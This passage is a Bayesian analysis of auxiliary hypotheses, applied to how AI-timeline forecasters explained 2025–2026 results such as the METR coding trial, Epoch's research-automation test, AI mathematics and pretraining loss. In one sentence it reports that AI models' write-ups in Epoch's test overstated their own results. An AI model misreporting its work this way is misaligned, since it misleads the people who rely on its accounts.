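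One finding Gershman discusses closely matches the difference between the two series of failures. In 1983 the psychologists Weber and Crocker gave people information that contradicted a stereotype about a group. In one version a few members had all the contradictory traits, and in the other the traits were spread over many members. People changed the stereotype more when the traits were spread out. Gershman's explanation is that people can treat a few very untypical members as outliers, which is one excuse used several times, but they need a separate excuse for each member when many are a little untypical. In a sorting task, people did put the untypical individuals into a group of their own.

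Gershman sees a parallel in rats. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will gradually stop freezing at the tone if the shocks stop, but the fear often returns later. It returns less if the experimenters present the tone without shocks in several places. One guess is that a rat can treat safe tones as a special case if it hears them in only one place.

A second experiment on people changed the auxiliary assumption directly. Dorfman, Bhui, Hughes and Gershman had people choose repeatedly between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold instead of rocks. Some players were told that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents of the mine with rocks, and others that a tycoon would sometimes replace them with gold. Players never found out when this had happened. Rocks may be weak evidence about the mine when a bandit could have put them there, so players in that condition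 should learn more from gold, while those told about the tycoon should learn more from rocks.

As predicted, the players learned more from bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit. They also learned more from good outcomes overall, which the story about the mines does not explain. Gershman suggests that this reflects people's general disposition. The experiment is better evidence than most of his examples because the experimenters supplied the excuse and could vary it. The stereotype study supports a Bayesian account less strongly, since other researchers have simulated its results using a network model with no explicit auxiliary hypotheses.

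Gershman says that motivated reasoning could also explain many of his examples, and he does not claim to have shown that people are rational. He says that nobody has yet done the systematic test, which would require measuring people's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods independently and then checking their conclusions.

The calculations above also limit how much a person can excuse on Gershman's account. He describes conspiracy theories as propping up one doubtful auxiliary with another. People who deny the Holocaust have to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If they answer that the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why the immigration figures don't match, and then why somebody falsified those figures. Gershman says that such a structure can be rational if its power to predict the data outweighs the penalty for its complexity. But these facts are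 what one would expect if the Holocaust happened, so r is about 1 and each independent excuse further lowers the odds that the denial is true. Only an extremely strong prior in favor of denial could survive this.

His advice on persuasion, to work on the auxiliaries before attacking the central belief, does follow from the formulas. When r is 1, someone who gives the auxiliary a probability of 0.6 will divide the odds on T by 2.5 if the prediction fails. If that person is first persuaded to raise that probability to 0.95, they will divide the odds by 20 after the same failure.

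### Will people who disagree eventually converge?

People often cite theorems about long-run agreement to show that priors "wash out". Leonard Savage gave a simple version in 1954. Suppose two people consider the same list of hypotheses, neither gives the true one a probability of zero, and they agree on how probable each hypothesis makes every result. If they see enough independent results of a kind that the hypotheses predict differently, both will almost certainly end up nearly sure of the true hypothesis.

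Under these conditions, two people can come to agree quickly. If one starts with a probability of 0.9 for T and the other with 0.1, and both give the auxiliaries a probability of 0.6 and set r at 1, then after five failures their probabilities for T are 0.084 and 0.001.

Suppose two people both start with T at 0.9 and the auxiliaries at 0.6 but disagree about r. One thinks the rivals explain the failures perfectly well, and the other puts r at 0.02 for every test. After ten failures, the first gives T a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.87, so the evidence has moved them apart. Savage's theorem doesn't apply, because they disagree about the likelihoods.

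In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem. If people agree on which entire courses of evidence have zero probability, their forecasts of future observations will almost certainly converge, even if they disagree on likelihoods. But two people who are each certain of a different r do not meet this condition, because they expect different long-run rates of failure if T is false, and each gives zero probability to the other's rate. If both had allowed for a range of values, a long enough record might have brought them into agreement.

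Even then, the theorem guarantees agreement about observations but not about T. Suppose two people start with T at 0.9 and r at 1, but one gives A 0.3 and the other gives it 0.9. After the first failure, they put T at 0.86 and 0.47. If they keep repeating the same test, they will agree about what to expect each time but never get closer on T, because every possibility they still consider predicts the same results. They need a different test, or a way to check A by itself.

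The theorems also put no limit on how long convergence takes. If r is 1 and the auxiliaries have a probability of 0.6, five failures lower the probability of T from 0.9 to below 0.1. If r is fixed at 0.02, it takes 149 consecutive failures, or about a century and a half at one good test a year. The theorems also assume that the list of possibilities is complete from the start, but defenders of a hypothesis keep thinking of new auxiliaries, and scientists sometimes produce a theory to which, as Hartmann points out, nobody had assigned a probability.

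*Beyond Bayesianism* argues against Hellman that nothing guarantees suitable priors, and that adding further conditions on priors only makes the Bayesian's problems worse. Convergence theorems do not easily answer this objection, because they need further conditions themselves. The hardest one to meet is that the two sides agree about the auxiliaries and the rival hypotheses, which is usually what they were arguing about.

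## Results that went against short and long AI timelines, and what was blamed

Forecasters of transformative AI fall roughly into two camps. One camp's core hypothesis is that it will arrive within a few years, and the other's is that it will take several decades. Both dates are still in the future, so results so far count for or against either hypothesis only given auxiliary assumptions about which signs come first.

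Forecasters seldom write down in advance which results would count against their forecasts. So we often have to reconstruct what a camp predicted, and it matters a good deal whether anyone made the prediction before the result or only afterwards.

### A trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down

Much of the case for short timelines concerns software. AI companies do their research largely by writing and running code, so AI that makes programmers much faster should also bring better AI sooner. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI tools from February to June 2025 made programmers faster.

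*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

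The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

The core hypothesis, that transformative AI is a few years away, implies nothing by itself about programmers in early 2025. Predicting a speedup also required assuming that the tools of the time could already help experts with code they knew well. Becker and colleagues looked for the fault in assumptions like this one by gathering evidence on 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, such as the size and quality standards of the projects and the developers' earlier experience with AI tools. But 16 developers are too few to separate 21 explanations reliably, especially one that applied to all the developers, such as the age of the tools.

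The trial did directly test the assumption that programmers can tell whether AI is helping them, and their estimate of its effect was off by 39 percentage points. This weakens one argument for short timelines even if the setting caused the slowdown, because people often cite engineers' impressions as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

METR could also check whether the tools had simply been too early in their development. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools, and in February 2026 it published the estimates with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

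| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later experiment, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. A worse problem was that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helped those people most, the estimates are too low. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals also suggest a greater speedup, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, since developers in the first trial had been wrong about what AI did for them.

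Other kinds of evidence give the excuse more support. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the hype about coding agents was exaggerated. By late January 2026 he wrote that the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence around December and changed software engineering. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers there could do. So those who blamed the tools of early 2025 were probably right, although nobody has cleanly repeated the trial.

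Blaming only the tools would have been wrong. AI's scores on coding benchmarks were one reason to expect a speedup. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Some of the fault therefore lay with the assumption that passing tests measures usefulness, and better tools don't remove that assumption.

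### Research that AI could not yet do

Most arguments for short timelines also assume that AI will soon take over AI research itself. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away. By May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was arguing in *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026) that AI could already automate a major component of the work. He cited METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026.

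In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated both results.

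This doesn't contradict Altman's prediction, which was for 2028. It would count against him only if he also believed that AI should be most of the way there by late 2026, which a forecaster who expects abilities to arrive suddenly need not believe. It counts more against anyone who thought AI research was already nearly automated.

A defender of short timelines can argue that the models were poorly prompted or equipped, that a single training method is a small sample, or that models a few months newer would have succeeded. Epoch tried two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Those models already had information about the human method, however, so they may have recalled part of the answer. The explanation that the original models were too old therefore remains untested. A fair test needs a discovery that isn't in the newest models' training data, which is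 hard to find because researchers usually publish their discoveries.

A study from July 2026 avoided this problem by using unpublished work. The researchers took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them. The papers' authors then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the agents' research in both cases. In its discussion of these case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* blames the benchmarks that had led people to expect more, because they use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify, while research can be much messier.

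The two studies used different questions and different judges, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain both failures. The failures are evidence against inferring research ability from engineering ability, which is roughly what forecasters do when they extrapolate from the length of coding tasks to automated research. They don't count against the 2028 dates themselves. Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed measure, a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could use such a list to name in advance the tasks they expect AI to automate next.

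The short-timeline camp kept its view after Epoch's result. Six weeks later, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, as soon as 2027. This forecast at least has a date that people can check, but "conceivably" would make it easy to explain away a lack of such advances in 2027.

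### The mathematics of 2026

Results in mathematics went against long timelines. The core hypothesis is that transformative AI is decades away, and the auxiliary assumption is that famous open problems need a kind of insight that AI will acquire only late in that period. Together they imply that AI would not be solving such problems in 2026.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems, which carry prizes of a million dollars each. He now complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss whatever AI has just done, claim that no one ever denied it was possible, and pick a new test. The complaint is fair if they did deny it, but his evidence is his own memory of what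 many people used to think, so it can't establish that any particular forecaster did.

The mathematician Terence Tao gave a more careful view shortly before the wave of results. He said AI had been very good at finding and solving the easiest problems. It had helped to solve about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős, with some six hundred to go. Tao was describing the present, but someone who extended his description a few years ahead would reasonably have expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved.

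*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with its internal Claude models.

### Were they mostly counterexamples?

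In August, before most of this had happened, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, sorted AI's results into two general kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. In others, AI had applied known techniques that human experts had not thought to use on those problems.

The point about counterexamples would matter if it were true in general, because searching through many candidates can sometimes turn up a counterexample, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. The point looked plausible at the time. In May an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and in the last days of July people announced that two more conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old.

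Anyone could also check this excuse by counting, and two counts contradict it by showing that AI depends on counterexamples no more than people do. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at the papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October and found that counterexamples settled 78 of the problems, or 21%. The counts are not fully independent, since some of the October results presumably appear in both, but they used different lists and agree closely.

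The claim about known techniques is harder to test, because "known" can mean almost anything. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which had seemed far out of reach. Leech and colleagues note that the proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that a favourite trick of his turned up in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The technique was therefore known, but Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and repeated the old observation that mathematicians get by on a few tricks, skilfully reused. If good mathematicians work this way, relying on known techniques does not limit AI much.

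People could also blame selection, since companies tend to announce their successes. When OpenAI published ten results in August, outsiders didn't know how many problems its model had failed to solve, and one guess was that it had solved at most 1% to 5% of those it tried. For the October release, the rate is known to be 9%, or 372 of about 4,000 problems. That is well under the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but 372 is still an extraordinary number of open problems to solve.

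Selection by the companies explains even less of djbinder's count, because he chose the problems by how often mathematicians had written about them. Companies didn't choose the problems in First Proof either. Mathematicians set its ten problems, and thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that four AI systems together got passing grades on seven of the ten, though any one system may not have solved all seven.

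A last possibility was that the companies had used so much computing power that the results were weak evidence of intelligence. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000. The theorem about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more. Most of the others cost little compared with employing a mathematician on the problem for a month.

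### Predictions that nobody made

These results don't settle when AI will transform the world. A forecaster with long timelines can accept that AI is superb at mathematics and give up the assumption that success in mathematics is a good sign of what AI will do next. Proofs are easier to check than most work, so an AI company can train a model on them and find out with little effort whether the model was right.

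Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold a version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change limits how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, and someone has to work out whether they can be shortened safely.

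On this view, AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis in November without anything having to change in hospitals or offices. Whether this is an after-the-fact rescue of their position depends on what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had said before. Their remark about fast progress in capabilities dates from November 2026, when the mathematical results were already famous, so it can't show that they expected those results. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is better evidence. In it they compared AI with electricity and the internet, said that calling it normal was not meant to understate its impact, and rejected the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. None of this implied that AI would fail to prove famous theorems.

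The mathematics therefore doesn't refute any prediction of theirs, but they get no credit for it either, since they hadn't forecast it. Aaronson's complaint applies instead to a forecaster who said in 2024 that AI would not solve a famous problem before 2040, and who now says that mathematics was always going to be easy for computers. That forecaster's prediction failed, and he responded by replacing an auxiliary assumption.

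Kapoor and colleagues do make testable predictions elsewhere. If the chasm is real, agents should keep failing at open-ended research while their scores on checkable tasks rise, and the three plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. A rapid transformation of ordinary working life would also count against their view. Mathematics may turn out to be an early case of the same gap between ability and effect. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) tells a story, which he doesn't offer as a prediction, in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls anyway.

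The chasm does not explain everything, though. Epoch's task in October had a measurable outcome, the gain from a training method, and the models could run experiments to test their ideas, but they still did badly. The time and money each check takes may matter more than whether an answer can be verified at all. A training experiment takes much more of both than having a computer check a formal proof. If so, cheaper experiments could narrow the chasm faster than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

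### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most recent dispute began with Pachocki's post, which gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to solve problems or answer questions. All 13 models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws imply that the curve should instead flatten under steady growth in computing power, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

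This counts against long timelines that depend on progress in pretraining running out. That assumption had looked sound for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The loss then dropped sharply. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation from inside a closed lab that pretraining has not levelled off. That holds for 2026, but OpenAI's figures show a near-plateau before then.

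According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Another worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model predicts, with GPT-4o in 2024. If nobody corrected for that change, the early decline might look slower than it was. But the change cannot explain a steeper fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

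*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the bend in the curve to OpenAI's recent history. It argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend, in much the same terms. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". If it is right, the bend shows OpenAI catching up after a delay, and explaining it doesn't require supposing that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

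This excuse can be tested, because a backlog at OpenAI should not bend another company's loss curve at the same time. Anthropic's chief science officer published its loss figures too, on 4 December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows them beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both series, as everyone expected. A sharp bend at Anthropic in early 2026 that no backlog there could explain would count against gw. Differences between the companies' data and tokenizers make the levels of loss hard to compare, but they matter less for the timing of a bend.

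Even a real acceleration in loss may not mean that AI capabilities are accelerating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on the same gap between loss and capability. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two broader indices of capability did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

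Other measures also give conflicting results. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures at about the time companies introduced models trained to reason at length. The fourth showed no acceleration, and Epoch suggested that that measure's rules were to blame, since they allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. That may be right, but it is another auxiliary assumption that nobody seems to have tested by relaxing the rules.

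The loss data contradict a forecast about pretraining quite strongly, but a forecast about transformative AI only weakly. Linking the two forecasts would have required someone to specify which abilities appear at which level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, remarked when he saw the chart that no one on Earth had predicted this.

### Whether the forecasts moved

The evidence on how much these results changed people's predicted dates is patchy. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. It asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

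These are long timelines, but the panel answered in April and May, before nearly all of the mathematics and before Epoch's test, so its dates can't show whether anyone discounted those results. Comparing them with an older survey doesn't show much of a trend either. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that in 2023 almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date is similar to the panel's, but the 2023 question included physical work, so the two forecasts are about different things.

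The best-known forecast of short timelines is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, whose members continue to revise their timelines. On 2 December, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, called the fall in loss a "remarkable acceleration" and cited their latest timelines update as one reason slowing down was urgent. They did not consider whether OpenAI had merely been catching up. The data fitted their view, but gw's explanation shows that they too needed an auxiliary assumption.

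Todd had been more careful with the same kind of evidence in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he considered four explanations for a burst of progress, including that AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. He thought two of the others were more plausible, but he could not rule any of them out.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR analysts of the loss data, provides the clearest example of someone revising a forecast in response to a result. Early in 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to complete, half the time, software tasks that take people 24 hours, with a range from about 15 to 40. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. By February the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, and she wrote that she had underestimated AI again. She could have blamed the measurement,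 since METR's tests include few very long tasks and their human completion times are often guesses. She gave this as a reason not to take the 12 hours literally, but she still changed her mind about the pace of progress.

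## How far prior confidence lets a timeline camp dismiss a result

Suppose a timeline camp gives its core hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and then a prediction based on it fails. How much confidence the camp can keep depends on that prior, on whether the rival camp's view made the result likely, and on how much the camp trusted its auxiliary assumption before the result came in. The probabilities below are illustrative unless a forecaster or a study supplied them.

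### Whether the other camp expected the result

Newton's theory lost almost no probability over its failed prediction about the moon because nearly all its rivals had the same difficulty, which is why Dorling set r at 1/50. Timeline camps usually can't justify so low a value because they disagree about how quickly AI is advancing. When progress falls short of what one camp predicted, it tends to be close to what the other expected. The result is then about as probable if T is false and A is true as it is if A is false, so r is close to 1.

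The table applies Dorling's formula to a camp that starts with T at 0.9.

| Probability of A before the result | T if r = 0.02 | T if r = 0.2 | T if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The mathematical results of 2026 belong near the right-hand column. Someone who expected transformative AI within a few years, and agreed with the long-timeline camp that famous open problems would be solved only shortly before it, would have expected the first solutions about now. Epoch AI's October test, in which two models failed to match a human-designed training method, belongs there too, with the camps reversed. People who think automated research is far off would have expected the models to fail.

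The argument fails for the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts for forecasts, gave them details of the study's design, and offered them an incentive to be accurate. Economists predicted that AI would cut completion times by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Both groups were further off than the developers. Earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%, so even someone who thought transformative AI was decades away would probably have expected the tools to help.

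Let A be the assumption that the trial was a fair test of what AI could do for programmers. If a slowdown had a 10% chance in a fair trial with T false, and a 50% chance in an unfair one, r is 0.2. A short-timeline camp that gave A a probability of 0.6 would lower its probability for T only from 0.9 to 0.87. Nobody sorted the experts by their timelines, so their forecasts are only indirect evidence of what the long-timeline camp would have said.

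A result that surprises both camps can still favor one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 questions whose answers are now known. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the domain experts did. If a result has a probability of 5% on one view and 20% on another, it is unlikely on both, but it still shifts the odds by a factor of 4 toward the second. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may be such a result. Nobody seems to have predicted it, but anyone who expected AI to speed up AI research soon should have found it less surprising than someone who expected the gains from pretraining to run out.

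### Doubt that was there beforehand

When r is 1, the camp's remaining protection comes from doubt about the auxiliary. The odds on T are multiplied by the probability the camp had given to A being false. A camp that starts with T at 0.9 will keep it above 0.8 only if it had given A a probability below 0.56, and above 0.5 only if that probability was below 0.89.

A camp therefore needs to know how probable it thought A was before the result. People easily remember doubts they never had, so their earlier statements are the best evidence. An explicit probability is ideal, but a warning published with the forecast also helps, as does any earlier argument in which they relied on A to support their view. A forecaster who cited rising benchmark scores in the spring as a sign of short timelines was trusting the benchmark, and can't claim in the autumn to have thought all along that it had only a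 0.3 probability of being reliable.

The coding trial shows how hard this can be to judge. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, written after the result, one participant described not submitting important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The same developer thought newer models could do vastly more with less guidance. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that anyone doubted the trial beforehand. The outside experts knew the design and still predicted savings of nearly 40%, so they can't have put much weight on such doubts.

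An excuse made after the result can still be right, and new evidence can support it. When METR later surveyed developers in its second experiment, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. That makes the participant's account of the first trial more believable. It doesn't establish how much holding back tasks distorted the first result, because by the second experiment AI tools were better and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

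In the trial, Becker and colleagues found evidence that 5 of 21 candidate factors contributed to the slowdown, evidence that 6 did not, and no clear evidence on the other 10. A camp can use findings like these to lower its probability for A, much as Mayo would want an independent test of the excuse. But it can't lower that probability merely because the prediction failed and then use the lower figure as the prior, because that would count the failure twice.

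### When the auxiliary is part of the case for T

The table assumes that T and A are independent. For AI timelines they often aren't, for the reason Strevens gave. People test short timelines with the same measurements that persuaded them of short timelines. Gershman thinks some link of this kind is natural, since different core hypotheses come with different auxiliaries.

Let a be the probability of A if T is true and b its probability if T is false. If the result is still equally probable on T and its rivals once A is false, Dorling's formula becomes:

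o'(T) = o(T) × (1 − a) / (1 − (1 − r) × b)

Suppose a camp gives short timelines (T) a probability of 0.9, and that this confidence rests heavily on the assumption that a benchmark measures the abilities that matter (A). The probability of A is a = 0.9 if T is true and b = 0.3 if T is false, which makes its overall probability 0.84. Suppose also that T and A together rule out the observed result, and that the result is r = 0.02 times as likely when T is false and A is true as when A is false. The failed prediction then lowers the probability of T to 0.56. If T and A were independent, with A still at 0.84, the probability of T would fall only to 0.89.

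So a small r does little for this camp, although it helped Newton a great deal. It puts the blame on the benchmark, but by the camp's own figures T has a probability of only 0.56 if the benchmark is at fault.

The link can also run the other way. Some forecasters expect the decisive abilities to arrive suddenly, so they think steady progress on a benchmark is less likely if transformative AI is near. If a is 0.3, b is 0.6 and r is 1, a lack of progress lowers T only from 0.9 to 0.86. Their position is consistent as long as they didn't treat earlier steady progress as strong evidence for short timelines.

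### One result can move two camps in opposite directions

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two sides can look at the same evidence and both become more confident without either being biased. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob have the same idea of what good chess looks like. They glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob believes that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

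Jern and colleagues prove that the same result can't move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if they agree on how probable the result is given each core hypothesis. For that to happen, some further factor has to affect the result, and the two people have to disagree about that factor. The paper cites Duhem's point that such factors are nearly always present.

Suppose T is the claim that transformative AI is a few years away, A is the assumption that public releases show how far companies have got, and E is a year in which no company releases a major new model. If T and A are both true, there should be a major release, so E has a probability of zero. If A is false, releases depend on the companies' plans instead. Companies close to transformative AI might keep their best models for their own research, while companies making slow progress might release something impressive to reassure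 investors.

| | A true: releases show progress | A false: releases follow other plans |
|---|---|---|
| T true: transformative AI is near | 0 | 0.6 |
| T false | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both camps accept these likelihoods and start with T at 0.5. One camp distrusts releases and gives A a probability of 0.2. The quiet year then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if T is true and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 if T is false, so the probability of T rises to about 0.59 (0.48 / 0.82). The other camp trusts releases and gives A a probability of 0.8. The quiet year then has a probability of 0.12 if T is true and 0.46 if T is false, so the probability of T falls to about 0.21.

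Neither camp has made a mistake, and their disagreement doesn't require different priors for T. The probability of T rises for anyone who gives A a probability below 0.375 and falls for anyone who gives it a higher one. The rise also requires the quiet year to be more probable under T than under its rivals when A is false, here 0.6 against 0.3. If both likelihoods were 0.3, the probability of T would fall in both camps, though by different amounts.

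In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues to see whether people reason like this. They asked 314 American adults to diagnose which of four invented diseases a patient had, using two contradictory test results. Two groups had seen different figures for how common the diseases were. Given the test results most likely to drive the groups apart, each group's confidence in the type of disease it already favoured should have risen from 65% to 83%.

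About 45% of participants became more confident, compared with 31% in a control condition, but the average change did not differ significantly from the control. People therefore diverged less than the ideal reasoner would have, which counts against the idea that people always exaggerate such disagreements. But participants had no stake in the invented diseases, so the experiment doesn't show how forecasters behave when their reputations depend on the answer.

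### Why some outcome has to count against the camp

The camp that distrusts releases pays a price for its gain. T must be true either together with a quiet year or together with a major release, and these two shares have to add up to the whole probability of T. So:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(not-E) × P(T given not-E)

The right-hand side is the expected posterior, the average of what T's probability might become, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It must equal the prior. So if one possible outcome would raise T's probability, another must lower it, and a camp can't consistently count some outcomes as favourable and all the rest as neutral.

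For the camp that distrusts releases, a quiet year has a probability of 0.41 and would raise T from 0.5 to 0.585, so a major release must lower T to 0.44. Anyone who would have counted a major release as a sign that transformative AI was close can't also count the quiet year as one. For the camp that trusts releases, a quiet year would lower T to 0.21 and a major release would raise it to 0.62.

The possible gains and losses in confidence needn't be the same size. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a process either succeeds half the time or has an unknown rate of success. After five successes in a row, an analyst who started undecided between the two gives the unknown rate a probability of 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of 0.80 and would raise this to 0.90. A failure has a probability of 0.20 and would lower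 it to 0.60. The loss is four times as large as the gain because a failure is a quarter as likely as a success.

A confident camp should similarly expect frequent small gains in its confidence in T and occasional large losses. If it thinks a prediction is 80% likely to come true, and raises its confidence in T by two percentage points when it does, it has to lower that confidence by eight points when it doesn't. A camp that lowers its confidence after a failure by no more than it raises it after a success is breaking the rule, unless it thought failure was at least as likely as success.

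The rule also limits how much support a camp can claim from passing a test whose failure it could dismiss. Take the top left entry in the first table, where T starts at 0.9, A at 0.6 and r is 0.02, and suppose the probability of E is one half if A is false. Failure lowers the probability of T by less than a third of a percentage point, so a camp with these beliefs may dismiss it, but success raises that probability by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to count as strong support.

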